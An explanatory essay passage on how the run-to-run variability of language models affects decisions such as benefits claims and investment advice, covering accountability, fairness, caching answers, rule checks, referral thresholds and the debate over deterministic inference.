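Cases are harder when either answer looks reasonable. Suzuki asked Claude Opus 5.5 five times whether a manufacturer's study of a blood glucose meter had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, the model answered "satisfied" and quoted one set of studies. In another, it answered "not satisfied" and quoted different studies from the same document. In the other three, it could not determine the answer. An expert who saw only one of these replies and looked up the quotation would have found it where the model said it was.

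The model could have supplied equally plausible reasons for the opposite result, but one view is that this doesn't matter. People often come across good reasons by accident, for instance through a colleague's passing remark, and the reasons only need to hold up when someone examines them. On this view, a caseworker who has examined the model's reasons and agrees with them has adopted them as their own.

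The objection is that a caseworker who would have agreed just as readily with the opposite reasons has not really decided anything. The reasons on file may be respectable, but the model's random draw, not those reasons, explains why this claimant was refused and the next one, in the same circumstances, was not.

Much of this disagreement depends on the factual question of what the caseworker would have done if the model had given the other answer. If they would have refused the claim anyway, chance played no part in the refusal. But the caseworker described earlier approves the claim whenever they don't follow the model, so every refusal they make depends on which answer the model happened to give. The reasons in the file would look the same in both cases.

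The office also can't fix a weak justification by asking the model afterwards why it refused the claim, because that request starts a new run and generates a new text. Han makes the same objection to explanations from an updated credit model. They may accurately describe how the new version works, but they don't account for a denial that the old version produced. An explanation has to connect the decision with the facts and rules that the system used at the time.

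### Who answers for the decision

The claimant cannot hold a random draw accountable, so the people who chose to use the model, configured it or relied on it must be responsible for the outcome. In the simplest arrangement, which Suzuki assumes for medical devices, the model prepares a preliminary assessment, a qualified expert checks it against the source, and the expert's own judgment goes into the official record. The expert remains responsible for that judgment, as the caseworker is for the decision on the claim.

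But the caseworker controls very little of what makes the answer vary. Managers chose the model and decided what the software would log. The provider decides whether customers can set the temperature, how its servers batch requests and when to replace the model. Holding the caseworker alone responsible for variation that the software never displayed would be unfair, and it would also be ineffective because the caseworker can't change it.

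Hsu and colleagues propose that each organisation keep a record for every agent it deploys. The record names an accountable owner and lists the model version, tools, access rights and operating environment, and when that configuration was in force. After a material change, such as a new model or wider access, the claim that the agent is reliable may no longer hold, and someone has to test it again. The named owner is responsible for the configuration and, unlike the caseworker, has authority over it.

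Hsu and colleagues sort AI agents into five levels, from those that only make suggestions to those that act without approval at the time. At the middle level, a person approves every material action. An organisation cannot claim to operate at this level if its logs show "reflexive acceptance", meaning that staff approve whatever the agent proposes. Run-to-run variability provides an unusually clear test of this. If a caseworker has accepted "eligible" and "not eligible" on two claims with the same facts, and the files give no reason for the difference, the approvals were probably reflexive.

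Han adds that the burden of proof should rise with the authority an organisation gives an agent. An agent that only summarises a loan application leaves the decision to a person, but if it can also deny the loan, it needs records that will stand up to an audit months later. If an organisation can't keep such records, Han says it should take back some of the agent's authority.

### Whether it is wrong for chance to decide

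The usual objection to chance is that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two claimants have the same circumstances and the model has a 30% chance of refusing each of them. If the office follows the model, their results will differ 42% of the time. A defender of the model could reply that the office treated both claimants equally because they faced the same risk of refusal. Someone who thinks fairness means equal chances would accept this, but the refused claimant probably would not, because benefits rules entitle everyone who meets the conditions to the benefit.

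Switching off the randomness only partly answers the objection. A deterministic system gives identical files identical answers, but few files match exactly. If a small change in how the caseworker words a fact changes the answer, two claimants in the same position could still get different results for an irrelevant reason.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is a moral concern only in special circumstances. One is when decision-makers in many places use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data. A person who is misjudged may then be shut out repeatedly.

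Randomness can also help, because it can prevent an applicant from getting the same result everywhere. Suppose ten employers screen the same applicant with the same model. They might all rely on one shared answer, or each might run the model separately, in which case the answers could differ.

| Chance that one run rejects the applicant | All ten reject, with one shared answer | All ten reject, with separate runs |
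|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 70% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An applicant with a 70% chance of rejection will average seven rejections from ten employers, whether or not the employers use separate runs. With separate runs, though, at least one employer almost always accepts the applicant, who may need only one job offer.

The argument barely applies to the benefits claimant. A claimant can normally apply to only one office, so separate draws cannot spread the risk. Benefits are also not scarce in the way that jobs are. When 300 equally qualified people apply for 100 jobs, 200 must be rejected, and a lottery is a defensible way to choose. But a claimant who meets the conditions is entitled to the benefit regardless of who else receives it, so a 30% chance of refusal is a 30% chance of error.

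Even where a lottery would be fair, a model's accidental variation is a poor substitute for one. People who design a lottery decide who may enter and what the odds should be, announce that chance will decide, and draw once. Nobody chose the caseworker's 70%, which results from the model's training and changes with the temperature setting. Two people with equally good claims may get different odds because of how somebody worded their files, and neither knows that chance played a part. A member of staff who dislikes the result can also run the model again.

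Randomness benefits the applicant who gets through at one employer in ten whether or not anyone planned it, so the figures in the table hold either way. But the protection is weakest for the people who need it most, those whom the model rejects almost every time. They would gain more if employers used models that make different mistakes, since a differently trained model might accept them. Unplanned protection can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If a provider lowered the default temperature, or a software company started saving and reusing answers to cut costs, every employer would reject the same applicants.

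## Designing tools and procedures around variation

An office that doesn't want its decisions to depend on chance can remove the variation between a model's runs, summarise it, show it to the person who decides, or use it as a source of ideas. The best choice depends mainly on whether the question has one correct answer and whether anyone can check it.

### Storing one answer

The simplest way to give identical claims the same answer is to run the model once and save its answer. The software builds a key from the facts of the claim, the instructions and the model version. When a later request has the same key, the software returns the saved answer instead of running the model again. This lowers the cost of repeated requests and stops a caseworker from rerunning the model until it gives the answer they want.

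If the key is the claim number, a claimant always gets the same answer, but another person in identical circumstances may get a different one. Treating the two alike requires a key built from the facts of their claims. Free text works badly because "lives with partner" and "shares a home with partner" don't match, so staff would have to enter savings, hours and household type in fixed fields.

A stored answer is still one random draw. Suppose 100 claimants have the same facts as the caseworker's case, all of them qualify, and the office always follows the model. If the office runs the model separately for each claimant, it wrongly refuses about 30 of them. If it reuses one stored answer, it has a 70% chance of refusing nobody and a 30% chance of refusing all 100. The average number of errors is the same, but staff are more likely to notice a mistake that affects 100 people, and they can correct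 all the cases together. Storing the majority answer from five runs would reduce the chance of a mass refusal to 16%.

Stored answers suit routine questions with stable rules, and an office has to delete them when the rules change. The evidence for them is indirect. In the experiment on New York apartment prices, people who all saw the same estimates became more consistent, but the estimates came from a statistical model, not from a stored AI answer.

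### Moving rules and arithmetic out of the model

Some parts of a decision don't need a language model. A model might find the savings figure in a bank statement, but ordinary software can compare that figure with the legal limit and get the same result every time.

*Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) tested this division of work on investment advice. A model received a portfolio and some cash, and had to recommend what to buy. The broker charged $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. Someone investing $900 would pay $2.50 for one order but $5.00 for two orders of $450. An ordinary program rejected any split that raised the fee, any order under $250 (where the fee would exceed 1%), and any plan that spent more cash than the customer had.

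The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 deliberately awkward scenarios, running each scenario three times at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of runs that broke no rule.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The bare request | 60% | 53% |
| The request and the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| The request and the finished fee calculations | 100% | 99% |

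Explaining the rules to the models hardly helped, while giving them the finished calculations removed almost every failure. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation rather than judgment. This conclusion fits GPT-5.5, whose invalid runs all involved costly splits or orders that were too small. It fits Opus less well, because Opus mostly failed by giving no amounts, which it did in 30 of its 72 runs with the bare request.

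Checks of this kind keep the variation within written limits, but they do not make the model repeatable. Two runs could recommend different shares and both pass. The checks are enough when any result within the limits is acceptable.

Automated checks work only for rules that a programmer can state exactly. A program can reject a reply that cites a document missing from the claimant's file, but it can't easily check whether a document in the file supports the conclusion. It also can't determine whether "partner" means a spouse or a flatmate.

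Ordinary software can also be wrong, but it repeats the same error every time. The researchers' own planning program previously split amounts between $625 and $1,000 into two orders, which cost the customer a second fee. They found the fault by running the program on a range of cash amounts, then added an automatic test for it. A fault that appears every time is much easier to find this way than one that appears only in some runs.

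### Referring a claim when runs disagree

If no program can check the answer, an office can run the model several times on the same claim and send the claim to a person if the answers differ. The software needs a threshold, such as "refer the claim unless all five runs agree".

Suppose the office has a queue of 1,000 claims. For 700 of them, the model answers each claim correctly in 98% of runs. Another 200 resemble the caseworker's claim, and the model gets each of them right in 70% of runs. The last 100 depend on a rule that changed after the model's training, and the model gets each of them wrong in 98% of runs. The table applies when runs are independent and the office accepts the model's answer on every claim it doesn't refer.

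| Procedure | Extra model calls | Claims referred | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no referral | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| Three runs, refer unless all agree | 2,000 | 173 | 100 |
| Five runs, refer unless at least four agree | 4,000 | 91 | 106 |
| Five runs, refer unless all agree | 4,000 | 243 | 91 |

If the staff who handle referrals make no mistakes, the strictest procedure prevents 81 errors with 243 referrals, or three referrals per error prevented. Accepting agreement among four out of five answers prevents 66 errors with 91 referrals. The second option is probably better for an office short of staff, because model calls are usually cheaper than an official's time. With the strictest threshold, the software can stop as soon as two answers differ, which cuts the extra calls from 4,000 to about 3,500.

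No threshold in the table catches many of the errors caused by the outdated rule. Under the strictest procedure, 90 of the 91 errors that pass come from those 100 claims, because the model usually gives the same wrong answer all five times. With more runs, the procedure would refer a few more of these claims, but mostly by chance.

Random checks work better here. If staff examine a random 5% of the claims that passed (38 claims), they should find four or five of these errors, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. Once they trace an error to the old rule, they can review every claim that depends on that rule.

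The investment audit shows a similar problem in a test of artificial advisers, which the researchers programmed to fail in particular ways. They ran each adviser five times on 120 scenarios. One recommended the same shares in every run but broke a rule in 42% of runs. Another kept changing its recommendations, with an average overlap of 0.13 between runs, but broke a rule in 5% of them. A referral system based on agreement between runs would have passed the first adviser and referred most of the second one's acceptable advice.

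These advisers show that stable answers can be wrong, but they don't show how often this happens in real models. In the multiple-choice test by Pinhanez and colleagues, which is closer to practice, disagreement among answers also revealed few of the larger Llama model's errors at the low temperature. An office should therefore test a threshold on old claims with known outcomes before relying on it.

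A measure of agreement between AI outputs has to cover everything in them that affects the person concerned. One AI adviser chose the same stocks every time but divided the money between them differently. Its stability score was a perfect 1 when only the stock names were compared, but 0.93 when the amounts were compared.

### Showing several answers at once

A caseworker who sees all the answers can look for the reason they differ, which a count of seven to three doesn't show. An interface can help by splitting each reply into passages and giving the same colour to those with the same role or similar wording. In the benefits claim, the colours might show that the working hours are the same in all ten replies, but that "partner" means a spouse in seven and a flatmate in three, so the caseworker knows to check which is correct.

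Swoopes and colleagues used Positional Diction Clustering for the highlighted display in their experiment. The display made no significant difference to participants' ratings, and the experiment did not test whether it improved their decisions.

Highlighting can mislead readers. Software that relies on wording could colour "savings are above the limit" and "savings are not above the limit" alike, because they share almost every word. Marking what the replies share may also make agreement look like confirmation, even though one model wrote every reply. For a decision with one correct answer, it seems safer to emphasise the differences and collapse the repeated text.

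The main drawback of showing every answer is the reading time. Participants had up to two minutes for a single reply and up to four for ten replies without highlighting, or 24 seconds per reply. That may be enough for short answers to a puzzle, but a caseworker who reads 240 words a minute would need 12.5 minutes to read ten 300-word replies. At 40 claims a day, that would mean more than eight hours of reading. Showing every answer makes sense only for a small number of difficult claims, perhaps the ones a disagreement threshold has already flagged.

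### Using variation for ideas and contested questions

Variation is useful when people want several ideas, and a stored answer would defeat the purpose. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which designers who saw only one solution tended to fixate on its features, while those who developed alternatives in parallel produced better and more varied work. Someone naming a product or planning a lesson can therefore run the model several times and keep whatever is good. Bad suggestions do little harm because the person can see that they are bad.

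Rerunning a prompt is a limited way to explore a contested question. A model may repeat one point of view in different words, and Ye and colleagues point to evidence that models give similar answers even when users ask for different perspectives. When the answers do differ, they don't show which assumption accounts for the difference.

One system varies the assumptions on purpose. When a user enters "Should we fear death?", it first offers a choice between treating death as total annihilation and treating it as a transition to something else. Each choice leads to further choices and finally to an answer. The user can go back, choose differently and see how the answer changes, or trace two answers back to the point where they split. The idea comes from multiverse analysis in statistics, in which researchers repeat an analysis under different defensible choices to see whether the conclusion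 holds.

Language models build these paths by generating the choices, checking that the options are distinct and that none is missing, and repairing any that fail. The researchers worked with an expert in each field to set the standards for the checks. This process takes more effort than pressing a "regenerate" button, and each new field requires another expert.

Fifteen people tried the system for philosophy, poetry or writing guidelines for AI behaviour. The philosophy group, for example, developed their ideas with ChatGPT and wrote an essay, then revised it after using the new system. Participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer, explore alternatives and understand how the answers were related.

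The evidence is encouraging but weak. Everyone used the ordinary tool first, so some of the improvement could come from doing the task a second time, and the findings rely on participants' own reports. The full system is also poorly suited to benefits claims, because a caseworker can't choose whichever assumption they prefer. But they could borrow the idea of finding the assumption the answer depends on, then check it against the file.

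In Chicago Booth's *AI's Random Responses Can Improve Decision-Making*, Veronika Ročková, a statistician at the University of Chicago, argues that relying on a single prediction is riskier than considering several possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. In her research on skin disease, a model repeatedly predicts which conditions a patient with certain characteristics might have. The researchers treat these varying predictions as a starting belief, or prior, and update it with data from real patients.

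This could help where real data are scarce, as with rare diseases, but the result depends on how much weight the predictions get. Suppose 6 of 20 real patients with certain symptoms have a condition, and the model names that condition in 60 of 100 runs. If each run counts as much as a patient, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{6+60}{20+100} = 55\%$$

If the 100 runs together count as much as five patients, the estimate is

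$$\frac{6+3}{20+5} = 36\%$$

Anyone can generate another thousand runs with little effort, so counting each run as a patient would let the model outweigh almost any amount of real evidence. Ročková accepts that the predictions may be biased but says they can still be useful as a distribution. The interview includes no measurements of how much they improve diagnosis, so it supports the method only as a reasonable idea.

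### The dispute over determinism

Researchers disagree about whether developers should try to eliminate variation at all. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model is a distribution over possible answers, and that showing only one fixed answer hides both the model's abilities and its failures. They object to the view, which they attribute to Thinking Machines Lab, that variation is a defect.

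Repeatable output lets engineers and auditors tell whether a change to the program or chance caused a test to fail. Suppose an office tests its software on 50 claims, and each test passes in 99% of runs. All 50 pass only about 61% of the time, even if nothing is wrong. An engineer who sees a failed test after changing the program therefore cannot tell whether the change caused it.

Joshi and colleagues agree that deterministic modes are essential for debugging and for testing updates, but they oppose making identical output the normal goal for models in use. They would rather keep the proportions of different answers stable, so that the caseworker's claim splits 70 to 30 whether the server is busy or quiet. They also want meaning to be stable, so that replies may differ in wording but not in substance.

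Their experiments mostly test whether combining several sampled answers improves accuracy. In sentiment and sarcasm detection, the majority answer from 16 samples was usually 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than a single zero-temperature answer, though the gain was only about 5 to 10 points for the strongest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. These results support combining samples, but they don't show that unrepeatable output is better. A deterministic server could in principle draw 16 samples from 16 fixed seeds and return the same majority every time.

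Testing randomness itself would require comparing one zero-temperature answer with one sampled answer. The result could favor either one, because at zero temperature the model may consistently give either the answer that is more common when sampling or the one that is less common.

Another problem with the test of written summaries is that the researchers used the same scores to pick the best of eight generated summaries and then to grade it. Llama 3's success rate rose from 48% to 64%, but this way of choosing makes a higher grade likely. Part of the scoring also compared each summary with one written by a person, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

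The measure used for reasoning problems, pass@16, counts a model as successful if any of 16 attempts is correct, whether or not a user could tell which one. One of the three problem sets consists of yes-or-no questions, so someone answering by coin toss would almost certainly be right at least once in 16 attempts.

The argument about safety is stronger because it follows from arithmetic. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply when sampled, 16 runs have a 15% chance of producing at least one. A test at zero temperature could miss the danger, so it makes sense to test a model under the settings its users will have. A service that answers only at zero temperature would not expose users to the same risk, although a reworded request might still produce the harmful reply.

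The published figures may also be unreliable. The paper labels one graph a "placeholder", describes the values in its reasoning table as "simulated", and refers to "our simulations" in its safety table. In one entry in the safety table, harmful replies rise from 3% of requests at zero temperature to 28% with eight samples, but it is unclear whether those numbers come from real model outputs.

Repeatability can help both attackers and defenders. Joshi and colleagues warn that once someone finds a request that defeats a deterministic model's safeguards, the request will keep working. But engineers can also reproduce the failure and confirm that they have fixed it.

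An office can use repeatable runs to find faults in its software and many sampled runs to see what else the model might have answered. The paper's subtitle, which claims that deterministic inference "kills", therefore overstates how opposed the two sides are.

### Rules for the person asking

Before reading the first answer, a caseworker should decide whether the claim needs several runs. Rerunning is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision and no quick check is available. It is better to check a doubtful savings figure in the file, or the wording of a rule in the rulebook, because another run can repeat the same mistake. A caseworker who dislikes an answer should check it rather than run the model again.

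The caseworker should also fix the number of runs in advance. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, three runs will produce both answers about 63% of the time, and five runs will do so about 83% of the time. Five is a reasonable number for a consequential claim if the answers are short. Each run should use identical text in a new conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. Rewording the question is also useful, but it tests whether the wording affects the answer, so the caseworker should count those answers separately.

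If the runs disagree, the caseworker should find out what the difference depends on and check that point, or refer the claim. Taking the majority answer is quicker, but makes sense only when mistakes would do little harm or when past cases show that the majority is usually right. If all the runs agree, the claim still needs whatever check it would have had after one run.

The record should include every reply, how many runs the caseworker planned, and what they planned to do if the answers differed. Barbieri and colleagues saved the provider, the model's name, the exact prompt, the full reply, the answer their software extracted from it, the time, and the reason the model stopped generating text.

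An early limit of 500 tokens cut off one model's replies, and the software recorded them as refusals. The researchers raised the limit to 4,000 tokens and began marking any reply it cut off. An office that saved only "no answer" could make the same mistake and refer a claim because the replies seemed to disagree, when one had only been cut off.
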